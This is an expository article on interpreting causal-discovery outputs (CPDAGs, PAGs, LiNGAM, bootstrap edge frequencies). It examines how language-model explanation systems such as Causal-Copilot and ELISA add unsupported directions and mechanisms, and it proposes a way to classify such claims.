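# Can language models be trusted to explain causal-discovery results? Unsupported mechanisms and how to check for them

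## What a causal-discovery result says and leaves open

Causal discovery is the inference of which variables cause which from data, usually observational data, under stated assumptions. Its algorithms return graphs and test statistics that few people outside the field can read. *Causal-Copilot* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) calls causal analysis "largely inaccessible to domain experts" and presents a system in which a large language model writes up the results in a report, so a doctor or a psychologist gets paragraphs instead of arrows and p-values. But an English sentence about two variables usually has a subject and an object, so the model can easily give a direction to a link that has none in the result. It may also call an indirect link direct, or add a biological mechanism that nobody measured. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma et al., 2026) warns that a fluent explanation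 can make such results sound more definitive than the method warrants. To spot these problems, readers need some knowledge of what the result itself means.

### Arrows and independences

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, relative to the variables in the graph. If A acts on B through C and nobody measured C, the arrow still runs from A to B. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains the arrow with a hypothetical experiment in which every other variable in the graph is held fixed. A and B then vary together if someone forces A to vary, but not if someone forces B to vary. This definition doesn't specify how A causes B, so the arrow may stand for one chemical step or many.

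Observational data don't come from an experiment, so many algorithms rely on patterns of independence. Two variables are independent when knowing one gives you no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when, once you know the third, learning one gives you no further information about the other.

The paths in a causal graph determine which independences it implies. On the paths A → C → B and A ← C → B, A and B are associated, and conditioning on C (comparing only cases with the same value of C) removes the association. On the path A → C ← B, C is a common effect, or collider. A and B start out independent, and conditioning on C makes them dependent. For example, rain and sprinkler use may be independent, but among wet lawns, learning that it did not rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. The general rule is called d-separation.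 A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between A and B, it d-separates them.

Inference from data back to graphs needs assumptions. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, list four:

- The causal Markov condition: each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. Every d-separation in the true graph then appears as an independence in the population.
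- Faithfulness, the converse: the population has no independences except those that d-separation implies.
- No hidden common causes, also known as causal sufficiency: the dataset includes every common cause of the measured variables.
- Correct statistical decisions: the tests find the independences that really hold, and no others.

Averin and colleagues consider the last of these the most fragile in practice. The standard algorithms also assume the graph has no feedback loops.

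### Three variables, three graphs

In an invented example, researchers measure three things in 500 people: interleukin-6 (IL-6), a signalling protein of the immune system; C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation; and a fatigue score. IL-6 correlates with CRP at 0.60, CRP with fatigue at 0.50, and IL-6 with fatigue at 0.31. We assume for now that the relations are linear and the variables Gaussian, so a zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence.

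The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by joining every pair with an undirected edge and then looks for reasons to delete edges. With 500 people all three correlations are far from zero, so the first round of tests deletes nothing. The second round conditions on one variable at a time. For IL-6 and fatigue given CRP, the partial correlation is

(0.31 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.01 / 0.693 ≈ 0.014.

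The usual test (Fisher's z) multiplies the transformed correlation by √(500 − 1 − 3), which gives 0.32 and a p-value of about 0.75. The algorithm treats the pair as independent given CRP and deletes the edge between them. The other two partial correlations are 0.54 for IL-6 and CRP given fatigue, and 0.41 for CRP and fatigue given IL-6, so those edges stay. What remains is a chain:

IL-6 – CRP – fatigue

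Next the algorithm looks for colliders. When two variables have no edge between them but share a neighbour, it asks whether the neighbour was in the set that made them independent. If not, the neighbour must be a collider, and both edges point into it. Here CRP was in that set, so CRP is not a collider. That excludes one of the four ways of directing the two edges and leaves three:

1. IL-6 → CRP → fatigue
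2. IL-6 ← CRP ← fatigue
3. IL-6 ← CRP → fatigue

In the first graph, inflammation leads to fatigue. In the second, fatigue raises CRP, which raises IL-6. In the third, CRP causes both IL-6 and fatigue. The graphs imply different effects on fatigue from a drug that lowers IL-6.

More data of the same kind would not show which of the three graphs is correct. In a linear model, each graph implies that the correlation between the end variables is the product of the two correlations along the chain, 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The observed correlation is 0.31, and all three graphs fit it equally well. They form an equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so independence tests cannot tell them apart. The undirected chain is the class's CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph). An edge in a CPDAG has an arrowhead only if it points the same way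 in every graph in the class, and is otherwise drawn as a plain line.

Anyone who writes "IL-6 raises CRP, which in turn causes fatigue" has picked one of the three graphs that fit the test results. The first half of the sentence may well be right, since according to physiology textbooks IL-6 stimulates the liver to make CRP, but that knowledge comes from outside the analysis. Once someone adds the arrow IL-6 → CRP, the second edge has to become CRP → fatigue, because the other direction would make CRP a collider, which the tests have excluded. The textbook fact therefore orients the whole graph, even though it concerns only the link between IL-6 and CRP. Adding it is legitimate if the analyst states the assumption, but if a language model adds it without saying so, the reader will take both arrows for findings.

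The graph has no edge between IL-6 and fatigue because the test did not detect a direct link (p = 0.75). The 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.10, so a weak direct link remains compatible with the data.

### When the data do give directions

Now change one number. Leave 0.60 and 0.50 as they are, and set the correlation between IL-6 and fatigue to 0. The first round of tests deletes that edge at once, without conditioning on anything. The partial correlation given CRP becomes

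(0 − 0.60 × 0.50) / 0.693 ≈ −0.43.

Two variables that were independent become strongly dependent after conditioning on CRP. No chain or fork can produce this pattern. CRP was not in the set that separated the other two, so the algorithm draws both arrows into it:

IL-6 → CRP ← fatigue

This equivalence class has only one member, so under the four assumptions the data alone determine the directions of two arrows. A narrative that reports these directions adds nothing to the result. It should report them even where they seem odd, as a clinician may find the arrow from fatigue to CRP.

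The direction of the arrow between CRP and fatigue depends on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel exactly by coincidence. Averin and colleagues illustrate a failure of faithfulness with two causal paths that cancel, and the same could happen here. Suppose that IL-6 actually raises CRP (standardised coefficient 0.60), CRP raises fatigue (0.78), and IL-6 also lowers fatigue directly (−0.47). The indirect effect of IL-6 on fatigue is 0.60 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47, which cancels the direct effect. This graph yields the same correlations of 0.60, 0.50 and 0, but its arrow between CRP and fatigue points the other way.

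Small samples can cause similar errors without any coincidence. If the original correlations of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.31 come from 50 people, the correlation of 0.31 has a p-value of about 0.03. Testing at the 1% level, the algorithm therefore deletes the edge between IL-6 and fatigue in the first round, before it conditions on CRP. The other two edges survive all their tests. Since CRP was not in the separating set, the algorithm makes it a collider. The resulting graph has two arrows where the larger sample gave none, and both are artefacts of low power. Averin and colleagues explain that, in general, a test that misses a real dependence can remove the separating set needed for correct orientation, and later orientation steps then spread the error.

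### Hidden common causes

The assumption that the dataset contains every common cause is often hard to believe. If an unmeasured variable drives both CRP and fatigue, an algorithm that makes this assumption will still draw an edge between them, and a reader will conclude that one causes the other. The fast causal inference (FCI) algorithm drops the assumption and outputs a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which represents an equivalence class of structures that may contain hidden common causes.

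Each end of an edge in a PAG is marked with a tail, an arrowhead or a circle. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2026) uses a tail or an arrowhead where every member of the class has that same mark, and a circle where the members differ. An arrowhead at B on the edge between A and B means that B does not cause A. It does not establish that A causes B, since a hidden common cause would explain the edge equally well.

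On the chain data, FCI returns IL-6 o–o CRP o–o fatigue, with a circle at every end. According to *The causal structure of galactic astrophysics* (2025), an edge of this kind is consistent with causation in either direction, an unobserved confounder (a hidden common cause), or a combination. For example, an unmeasured infection could raise both IL-6 and CRP, and CRP could then cause fatigue. But at most one of the two links can involve a hidden common cause. If both did, CRP would be a collider on the path through those causes, and conditioning on it could not have made IL-6 and fatigue independent.

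FCI preserves more of the result for the collider data, but not all of it. It returns IL-6 o→ CRP ←o fatigue. The arrowheads at CRP remain, so CRP causes neither IL-6 nor fatigue. We can no longer conclude that IL-6 causes CRP, because a hidden common cause could explain the link between them.

Even a full arrow means less in a PAG, the output of FCI, than in a CPDAG, the output of PC. The edge table in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) defines A → B to mean that A causes B, directly or indirectly, possibly through other measured variables, and that the two may also have an unmeasured confounder. Biza, Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues (2024) read the arrow the same way in *Towards Automated Causal Discovery*. "A directly causes B" is therefore a correct reading of an arrow from PC but overstates an arrow from FCI.

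*Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) uses "o-o" for both the undirected edge of a CPDAG and the PAG edge that allows for a hidden common cause. A language model given "IL-6 o-o CRP" without the name of the algorithm cannot determine which of these edges it is describing.

### What other methods assume

PC and FCI are constraint-based methods, which test independences and keep the graphs that fit. Greedy equivalence search (GES), the best-known score-based method, adds and removes edges to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Glymour and colleagues note that with enough data GES converges on the same equivalence class as PC, under nearly the same assumptions, though the two may differ on finite samples. Switching from PC to GES would not orient the chain, because the three graphs fit equally well and have the same number of parameters,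 so they get the same score.

Functional methods do give directions, but they require assumptions about the form of the relation. The simplest case is the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which assumes that Y = bX + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the cause X and at most one of X and ε is Gaussian. Regressing Y on X leaves a residual that is independent of X, whereas regressing X on Y leaves one that is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it. This asymmetry shows which variable is the cause, provided that there is no hidden common cause. The asymmetry vanishes when everything is linear and Gaussian, so LiNGAM can't determine the directions in the constructed example, where the variables are Gaussian. If they had been strongly skewed, LiNGAM could have distinguished between the three graphs.

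*Causal-learn* (2023), which describes a Python library of that name, says that constraint-based and score-based methods can only identify equivalence classes, while functional models can determine the whole structure but involve certain trade-offs. Zhu and colleagues applied one functional model, LiNGAM, to a health survey of 9,227 school pupils, partly because it returns a single graph without undirected edges. They take the result as evidence that risky behaviour is more likely a cause of being bullied than an effect of it, a question on which psychologists disagree. LiNGAM infers the direction from the shape of the distributions, assuming linear effects and no hidden common causes. If those assumptions fail, it still returns a graph with arrows that look no different. Zhu and colleagues advise treating the graph as a template for hypotheses rather than a definitive model.

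The name of the method is thus part of the result. The same arrow from PC, FCI and LiNGAM supports different sentences.

### The number beside the edge

Many programs attach a frequency to each edge. The analyst draws hundreds of bootstrap samples (new datasets made by sampling rows from the original with replacement), reruns the algorithm on each, and counts how often the edge comes back. A frequency of 0.95 means that the edge came back in 95% of the samples. A language model can easily misreport this as a 95% chance that the edge is real.

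The frequency estimates the probability that this procedure, with these settings, would return the edge. Biza and colleagues say explicitly that it is not the probability that the edge is real. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023) states more precisely that, with enough data and resamples, the frequency should approach the rate at which the method would return the edge on fresh datasets from the same source. An edge that the method draws by mistake every time will therefore have a frequency close to 1. For example, if a hidden cause lies behind the link between CRP and fatigue, PC will draw the edge in nearly every resample.

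*Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (2026) reports conflicting results from two methods applied to the same brain-imaging recordings. Across 500 bootstrap samples, one method placed component SC3 upstream of component SC2 with a frequency of 0.79, while the other placed SC2 upstream of SC3 with a frequency of 0.86. Both results are stable, but they cannot both be true in a graph without feedback loops.

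How close the frequencies come to real probabilities also depends on technical choices that readers are rarely told about. Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025), in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, generated data from known graphs and compared the frequency of each edge with the truth. In sparse random graphs of 100 variables, frequencies from repeated 90% subsamples were off by less than 0.02 on average. With the ordinary bootstrap, the error could stay at 0.07 to 0.08 even with 10,240 observations. This happens because a bootstrap sample repeats rows. A sample of n people carries only about as much information as n/2 different people, so an algorithm that still uses n as the sample size includes too many edges. These figures are reassuring, but they come from simulations without hidden common causes, and they cover only whether two variables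 are adjacent, not the direction of the edge, which is where narratives most often need support.

The conventions for direction are loose. Zhu and colleagues pass on a recommendation to keep edges that appear in more than 85% of samples and whose direction is consistent in more than 50%. An edge that points one way in 51 samples out of 100 would pass the direction test. If the output is a CPDAG, a frequency of 0.98 for the line between IL-6 and CRP gives no information about direction.

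### The strongest sentence each mark permits

Some methods infer hidden variables and draw them as nodes, which are easy to overinterpret. Zheng and colleagues discuss an analysis of a 50-item personality questionnaire in which many items written for the same trait group around a common hidden node. The algorithm found only that certain answers vary together as if they shared an unmeasured cause. A reader who labels the node "conscientiousness" gets that name from the wording of the items. The node may match the trait, mix several groups of questions, reflect a habit of ticking "agree", or result from the method's own assumptions.

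In time series, a Granger relation from A to B means that past values of A improve the prediction of B beyond what B's own past provides. For example, a falling barometer helps predict rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. Concluding that intervening on A would change B requires further assumptions, above all that no third series drives both.

The table gives the strongest claim that each mark supports. Each claim holds only under the assumptions of the method that produced the mark. The rows for PAGs do not account for selection, which occurs when a person's values on the variables affect whether they enter the dataset.

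| Mark | Strongest sentence it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A → B in a CPDAG, or from LiNGAM | A is a direct cause of B, relative to the measured variables. | The steps by which A affects B |
| A – B in a CPDAG | A and B are directly linked: one causes the other. | Which is the cause |
| No edge between A and B | The analysis found no direct link between A and B. | A link too weak for the sample to reveal; indirect effects |
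| A → B in a PAG | A is a cause of B, and B is not a cause of A. | Whether the effect is direct; whether a hidden common cause adds to the association |
| A o→ B in a PAG | B is not a cause of A. | Whether A causes B, a hidden common cause links them, or both |
| A ↔ B in a PAG | Neither causes the other; they share a hidden common cause. | What the hidden cause is |
| A o–o B in a PAG | A and B are linked in a way that the other measured variables do not explain away. | Causation in either direction, a hidden common cause, or a combination |
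| Hidden (latent) node | These measured variables behave as if they shared an unmeasured cause. | What the node is: the data contain a pattern of association and no name for it |
| Granger relation from A to B | Past values of A help to predict B beyond B's own past. | What would happen to B if someone changed A, since a third series may drive both |
| Frequency of 0.90 on an edge | The procedure returned this edge in 90% of resamples. | Whether the edge is true |

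## How a language model turns the result into an explanation

Suppose a program takes the chain from the 500 people, IL-6 – CRP – fatigue, and asks a language model to explain the causal relationships to clinicians. The following narrative is constructed, and no actual model produced it:

1. IL-6 and CRP are linked (r = 0.60).
2. IL-6 raises CRP.
3. It does so by activating STAT3 in the liver.
4. CRP causes fatigue by crossing the blood-brain barrier.
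5. CRP carries the whole effect of IL-6 on fatigue.
6. Lowering IL-6 should relieve fatigue.

STAT3 is a protein that switches genes on inside cells, and the blood-brain barrier keeps most molecules in the blood out of the brain. The researchers measured neither. Only sentence 1 comes entirely from the statistics, but all six sentences have the same tone, so a reader who sees only the prose can't tell which parts come from the data. Following the result from the graph to the finished report shows how the rest gets in.

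### What goes into the prompt

A program first has to convert the graph into something the model can read, and each format leaves something out.

| Input | What can go missing |
|---|---|
| Table of edges with the columns "cause" and "effect" | Undirected lines and circle marks, which fit neither column; pairs that have no edge |
| Picture of the graph | The small marks at the ends of edges, if the model misreads them; the numbers |
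| Correlations or coefficients | Sample size and margin of error; whether the analyst had to assume a direction to estimate them |
| Bootstrap frequencies | Whether they count the link or its direction |
| Name of the algorithm | The significance level of the tests; whether a second method added some of the arrows |

Sample size matters most for absent edges. "No edge between IL-6 and fatigue" reads the same whether the study had 500 people or 50. With 500, the confidence interval for the partial correlation is consistent only with a weak direct link. With 50 people and the same partial correlation, the interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.29, so the direct effect could be substantial. A model that receives neither the interval nor the sample size could write sentence 5 in both cases.

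The variable names bring in knowledge that the analysis didn't produce. If the variables are renamed X1, X2 and X3 and every number stays the same, the model can still report the correlation and may still guess a direction, but nothing would lead it to mention STAT3 or the liver. The names can't be left out, though, because an explanation about X1 is of no use to a clinician. A description of the domain also brings in outside information. If the prompt introduces the data as "a study of how inflammation causes fatigue", it already contains a direction for the second edge.

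### From instructions to sentences

The wording of the request also affects the explanation. "Explain how these variables affect each other" implies that they do and that there is a mechanism to describe. For an undirected edge, the correct answer is that the data don't determine the direction, but that answer may look like a failure to do the task.

The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token and draws one with probability

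pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. The scores depend on the prompt, on the text so far, and on what the model learned in training. After "IL-6 raises CRP by activating", a model trained on immunology papers will probably give "STAT3" a high score even though the word appears nowhere in the prompt. The output carries no mark that separates words with a basis in the prompt from words with a basis in training. Earlier sentences also shape later ones: once sentence 2 has given the link a direction, sentence 3 has something to explain.

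Developers often lower the temperature to make the output more reproducible, but this doesn't tie the text more closely to the data. If one continuation scores one point higher than another, the odds in its favour are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, they are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. If the higher-scoring continuation is a textbook mechanism, a low temperature makes the model add it more consistently.

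### Causal-Copilot

Causal-Copilot, which Wang and colleagues built to automate the whole analysis, uses a language model long before there is a result to explain. During preprocessing, the model receives the variable names and types and writes background notes about the domain. These notes go into the prompt for choosing an algorithm, along with the column names, summary statistics and the user's request. That prompt instructs the model to put the user's domain knowledge above general best practice. A second prompt, for ranking the candidate algorithms, has the model infer from the dataset and column names whether the data are real. Names can therefore influence which algorithm runs, and so what an arrow in the result means.

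A hybrid method runs an algorithm such as PC or GES, then orients the remaining undirected edges by applying a functional model to pairs of variables. In the resulting graph, some arrows are based on independence tests and others on assumptions about noise. The explanation can't distinguish them unless the prompt records which are which.

After producing a graph, the system reruns the analysis on bootstrap samples. It adds missing edges that have high confidence, removes weak ones, and passes those of moderate confidence to the language model. The model works through these edges node by node, assessing whether each is plausible and which way it should point. It may restore a plausible edge with weak statistical support, or delete or reverse an edge that has statistical support but seems implausible. Wang and colleagues treat these judgements as "soft suggestions" and don't let the model override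 high-confidence bootstrap decisions. The user can then reject edges or add constraints, and the system can rerun the affected steps.

The limit on overriding sensibly keeps the model from discarding a stable result merely because it is surprising. But it does little when an edge's direction is open, because a high frequency for an undirected edge only keeps the model from rejecting the edge. The description of this step gives no cut-offs for "moderate" and "high", and no rule for edges whose presence is certain but whose direction is open.

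At the end, the model fills in a template with a summary of the dataset, the reasons for choosing the algorithm, and explanations of the graph. The system then compiles the completed template into a PDF.

Wang and colleagues tested Causal-Copilot's graphs but not its written explanations. In a simulated "clinical" scenario with 25 variables, missing values and measurement error, the system reached an F1 score (which combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges found) of 0.69. FCI alone reached 0.61, and GPT-4o, choosing algorithms without the system's diagnostics and stored expertise, reached 0.04. Causal-Copilot did well at choosing an algorithm, but these scores are little evidence of how well the later steps work. Before scoring, Wang and colleagues converted every CPDAG and PAG into one fully directed member of its equivalence class, so the score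 doesn't measure whether a method was right to leave a direction undecided. The data also came from random graphs, whose variables have no real-world meaning, so there was hardly anything for the plausibility review to assess.

### What the system wrote about earthquakes

The paper's case study is a generated report on 123 earthquake records, with columns for year, month, day, Richter magnitude, area, region and deaths. Before the results, the report lists eight possible relations that the language model generated. One is that magnitude affects deaths. Another is that magnitude affects area, because stronger earthquakes generally affect larger areas.

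The time-series algorithm DYNOTEARS then produced an initial graph, and the model explained it edge by edge. In the graph, year influences month and area, which the model described as "setting a temporal and geographic framework". Month affects day and magnitude, which it described as a link between time and the severity of seismic activity. Deaths depend on month, day, area and region. Five of the model's eight guesses reappear in this explanation, but the link from magnitude to deaths does not, and the explanation doesn't mention that it is missing.

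This narrative seems to follow the graph quite closely, but it is still misleading. An experienced analyst who saw an arrow from year to month would suspect a problem with the data or the method. The records appear to be sorted by date, so the algorithm may have picked up their order. The language model instead interpreted each arrow. It also left out whether an effect operates within one time step or from an earlier step to a later one, a distinction that DYNOTEARS makes.

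The column "area" presumably has one definition, but the model evidently didn't have it and interpreted the name differently in different passages. In the list of guesses, "area" is the area that an earthquake affects, while in the explanation of the graph it is "geographical context". A later passage, which proposes estimating the effect of area on deaths, suggests that it might mean size, population density or geographical features, and then discusses health policy.

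The section that should explain the variables contains only a stray chatbot reply: "Certainly! Please provide the content for Section 1 and Section 3". Any reader will notice that, but the shifting sense of "area" is easier to miss because each sentence makes sense on its own. We can't tell from one report how common such errors are, but Wang and colleagues chose this one to demonstrate the system's practical use.

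### When the same model reviews and explains

Using the same model for plausibility review and explanation creates a further problem. Suppose the model reviews the running example and changes IL-6 – CRP to IL-6 → CRP because textbooks give that direction, which also fixes the second edge as CRP → fatigue. It then receives the directed graph and explains the first arrow with STAT3. Both the direction and the mechanism now come from the language model, and the data support only a link between IL-6 and CRP. But a reader who thinks the arrow came from the causal-discovery algorithm will trust both more because the mechanism fits the arrow.

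Bayes' rule shows what has gone wrong. A plausible explanation should raise the odds that an arrow is right by the factor

P(plausible explanation | arrow right) / P(plausible explanation | arrow wrong).

If an immunologist who had no part in making the graph can find a good explanation for 80% of correct arrows and 40% of incorrect ones, each explanation found doubles the odds that the arrow is correct. But if the model has already removed or reversed every arrow it couldn't explain, it will find a plausible explanation for nearly all the remaining arrows, right or wrong, so each explanation barely changes the odds. A reader who still doubles them is counting the model's knowledge twice, once in the review and once in the explanation.

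The review can still be useful, since background knowledge can improve a graph. In Causal-Copilot, the circularity affects only the edges that the model was free to change. Readers need to know which edges those are, so a report should list every edge that the model added, removed or turned, with the reason for each change. Having a different model write the explanation would only partly help, because both models will have learned from much the same literature.

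### ELISA

Some developers give the model less freedom. Coser (2026), in *ELISA (Embedding-Linked Interactive Single-cell Agent)*, describes a system for single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. ELISA does no causal discovery, but it also has to turn statistics about familiar names into biological explanations. The system retrieves the groups of cells relevant to a user's question, and a language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.2) interprets the results. The prompt contains only the retrieved data, gene statistics, and scores for pathways and cell interactions. Coser instructs the model to avoid outside literature and causal claims. Coser thinks that without a strict separation of data and interpretation, the model would "inevitably introduce plausible-sounding but unsupported claims".

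The evidence also has to fit into the prompt. According to Coser's preprint, *ELISA* (2026), the system stores statistics for up to 10,000 genes per group of cells but passes only the top five to the language model, along with at most ten pathway scores and twenty interactions. The model therefore receives the strongest signals without the many weaker ones that might put them in context.

ELISA also has a discovery mode with looser rules, in which the model writes four sections: evidence from the dataset, established biology, the consistency between them, and new hypotheses in cautious wording. The prompt supplies no text on established biology, so the model has to write that section largely from its training. The headings at least show readers which kind of content they are reading, but even cautious hypotheses can go well beyond the measurements. For lung tissue from people with cystic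 fibrosis, Coser lists the hypothesis that signalling between the proteins CALR and LRP1 points to altered clearance of dying cells, which contributes to inflammation. ELISA scores such a pair by multiplying the fraction of cells in one group that express the first gene by the fraction in another group that express the second. This score does not measure binding, signalling or the clearance of cells.

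As evidence that the restrictions work, the preprint traces one example in full. The query was about an immune checkpoint formed by HLA-E and the receptor NKG2A. Among CD8 T cells, a type of immune cell, expression of the receptor's gene, KLRC1, was about 16 times higher in patients than in controls, and HLA-E was also higher. The model's summary correctly reported that both were raised, which shows that the model can stay within its evidence. However, the query had already named the checkpoint and the inhibition of CD8 T cells, so the model didn't have to supply a mechanism.

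In the broader evaluation, ELISA's reports on six datasets had a mean score of 0.88 for recovering the original studies' findings. The score averages four measures that reward reproducing published findings, and none of them penalizes unsupported additions. A report with every published finding and ten invented mechanisms would score as high as one without the inventions. An expert reviewed the new hypotheses, but under the protocol, "unsupported" means contradicted by existing evidence, and a coherent mechanism with no evidence either way counts as "novel". Coser also doesn't compare reports written with and without the prohibitions, so the evaluation can't show how much the prohibitions help.

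### The postoperative-pain system

Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, restrict the model further. They trained ten prediction models on 197 patients to estimate who would have poor pain control after abdominal surgery. For each patient the language model receives the feature values, the predicted risk, and the contribution of each feature to that risk. To estimate a contribution, they randomly permute the feature's values and record how much the prediction changes:

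φᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ with feature j permuted).

This measures a feature's influence on the prediction, which may differ from its influence on the patient. The instructions prohibit new diagnoses, treatment recommendations, causal inferences and unsupported medical conclusions.

The model has much less to invent here because its input already includes which features mattered and by how much. But the input still leaves out some context. For example, one patient's pain score fell from 5 at four hours to 2 at eight hours. Wang, Jian and Wu explain that they couldn't tell whether this was natural recovery or the effect of extra painkillers, because they had no time-stamped records. The input includes the fall but not this caveat, so the model could easily describe the patient as recovering.

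Wang, Jian and Wu checked all the narratives by hand against the numbers and describe them as consistent with the feature contributions. They don't report how many needed correction, so we can't tell whether the prohibitions or the human check kept the narratives within the evidence. They acknowledge that manual checking can't rule out every error, and recommend automated checks.

The prohibitions also apply only to text the model writes. In their account of the results, Wang, Jian and Wu note that predicted risk rises once body mass index passes about 27, "potentially due to altered pharmacokinetics or inflammatory profiles". The study measured neither. The wording is cautious and such remarks are common in medical papers, but their instructions would probably have barred the language model from making this one.

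## Sorting the claims by what the data can support

Wang, Jian and Wu's sentence about body mass index combines a claim about a pattern in their model's predictions with a biological explanation that they didn't measure. A reviewer who marks the whole sentence right or wrong will misjudge one of the two claims. It is better to split a narrative into single claims and then ask what evidence each one needs.

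### Splitting the narrative

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a fact-checking tool that uses a language model to extract claims in three stages. It first selects the sentences with verifiable content and removes the rest, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally rewrites what remains as claims that make sense on their own. For example, sentence 3 of the constructed narrative, "It does so by activating STAT3 in the liver", would become "IL-6 raises CRP by activating STAT3 in the liver".

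Causal narratives need different rules from ordinary fact-checking about which sentences to discard. The extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) excludes suggestions, pure conclusions and unattributed speculation, because it is meant to extract claims that a web search could confirm. It would probably drop "Lowering IL-6 should relieve fatigue", the sentence most likely to affect a patient. Claimify also drops any sentence whose ambiguity it can't resolve. "CRP links IL-6 to fatigue" could describe CRP's position in the graph or an effect that passes through CRP, and a clinician will settle on one reading anyway. A checker should keep ambiguous sentences like this one and class them by their stronger reading until someone rewrites them.

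Some sentences combine a fact with the writer's interpretation. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence says that John stressed how much executives had supported him, then adds a phrase about the value of mentorship, which may be John's view or the writer's. The same structure appears in "IL-6 and CRP are linked (r = 0.60), reflecting the liver's response to inflammation", where only the correlation comes from the output.

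How finely to split claims is partly a matter of taste. *CLATTER* (2025) requires claims that cannot be broken into smaller units with distinct truth values. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this has no clear endpoint, since a claim about a plastic bag ban in California can be reduced to "California exists". Here, we can stop once each claim belongs to a single class.

### Four classes of claim

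| Class | What the claim adds to the output | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restated result | Nothing | The output itself, read under the method's assumptions |
| Strengthened result | A firmer statement about the measured variables | A stated assumption, or new data, that rules out the graphs in which the claim fails |
| Added mechanism | Steps or entities that nobody measured | Measurements of those steps, or outside studies that the text names |
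| Recommendation | Advice to act | Evidence that the action changes the outcome, and a weighing of harms and costs |

A claim is a recommendation if it advises an action or presents something as worth acting on. Otherwise, it is an added mechanism if it explains an effect through something outside the dataset. The remaining claims concern only the measured variables. They are restated results if they hold in every graph that fits the output, and strengthened results if they do not. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a causal claim likewise follows from the independences if and only if it holds in every graph of the equivalence class.

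The prompt in that work also includes a warning against concluding "direction is unknown, therefore No". The output supports some causal claims even though neither edge in the chain has a direction. All three graphs have at least one arrow leading out of CRP, so "CRP is a cause of IL-6, of fatigue, or of both" is a restated result. "IL-6 and fatigue both cause CRP" holds in none of the graphs, so it contradicts the output, and the writer should correct it rather than look for supporting evidence.

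The six sentences contain seven claims:

| Claim | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. IL-6 and CRP are linked (r = 0.60). | Restated result | The output contains the link and the number. |
| 2. IL-6 raises CRP. | Strengthened result | It holds in one of the three graphs. |
| 3. IL-6 raises CRP by activating STAT3 in the liver. | Added mechanism | Nobody measured STAT3. |
| 4a. CRP causes fatigue. | Strengthened result | It holds in two of the three graphs. |
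| 4b. CRP does so by crossing the blood-brain barrier. | Added mechanism | Nobody measured CRP in the brain. |
| 5. CRP carries the whole effect of IL-6 on fatigue. | Strengthened result | In two of the graphs, IL-6 has no effect on fatigue. |
| 6. Lowering IL-6 should relieve fatigue. | Recommendation | It predicts a benefit from treatment. |

Sentence 5 assumes that IL-6 affects fatigue, which is true only in IL-6 → CRP → fatigue. The assumption is easy to miss because the sentence seems only to restate that the graph has no edge between IL-6 and fatigue. Even in IL-6 → CRP → fatigue, "whole" is too strong, because the confidence interval for the partial correlation reaches 0.10. That value would correspond to a direct effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.3 through CRP.

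A sentence can make a recommendation without using the word "should". *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, found that some authors discussed risk factors as targets for intervention, which it treats as an implicit causal definition. "IL-6 is a promising target in fatigue" therefore belongs with sentence 6, although it has no causal verb.

Hedged claims are harder to classify. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a claim as a hypothesis together with its strength, its boundary of applicability and its modal status (such as possible, supported or demonstrated). Changing "CRP causes fatigue" to "CRP may cause fatigue" alters the modal status but not the hypothesis. If "may" means that the data are compatible with this direction, the sentence restates a result. But the data are equally compatible with fatigue raising CRP,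 and a narrative that mentions only one possibility will leave readers thinking that the analysis favoured it. Adding "may" to the blood-brain barrier claim doesn't change its class, because the mechanism still comes from outside the data.

Reviewers will disagree about some of these cases. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, raters who specialised in causal inference often disagreed despite clear criteria, more about how strong a causal claim was than about whether there was one. Ratings from language models also vary. When five models compared evidence with claims in interpretability papers for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the share they rated as overclaiming ranged from 34% to 63%. Reviewers need judgement mostly to decide what an English sentence means. After that, anyone can check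 a claim about measured variables against the three graphs.

### Unsupported is different from false

Sentence 3 is biologically accurate. According to *Pentraxins*, a review of the protein family that includes CRP, the liver makes most circulating CRP, and IL-6 switches on its production mainly through STAT3 and a second protein, C/EBPβ. But the data from the 500 people in the example provide no evidence for any of this. The three correlations could be exactly the same if IL-6 acted only through C/EBPβ.

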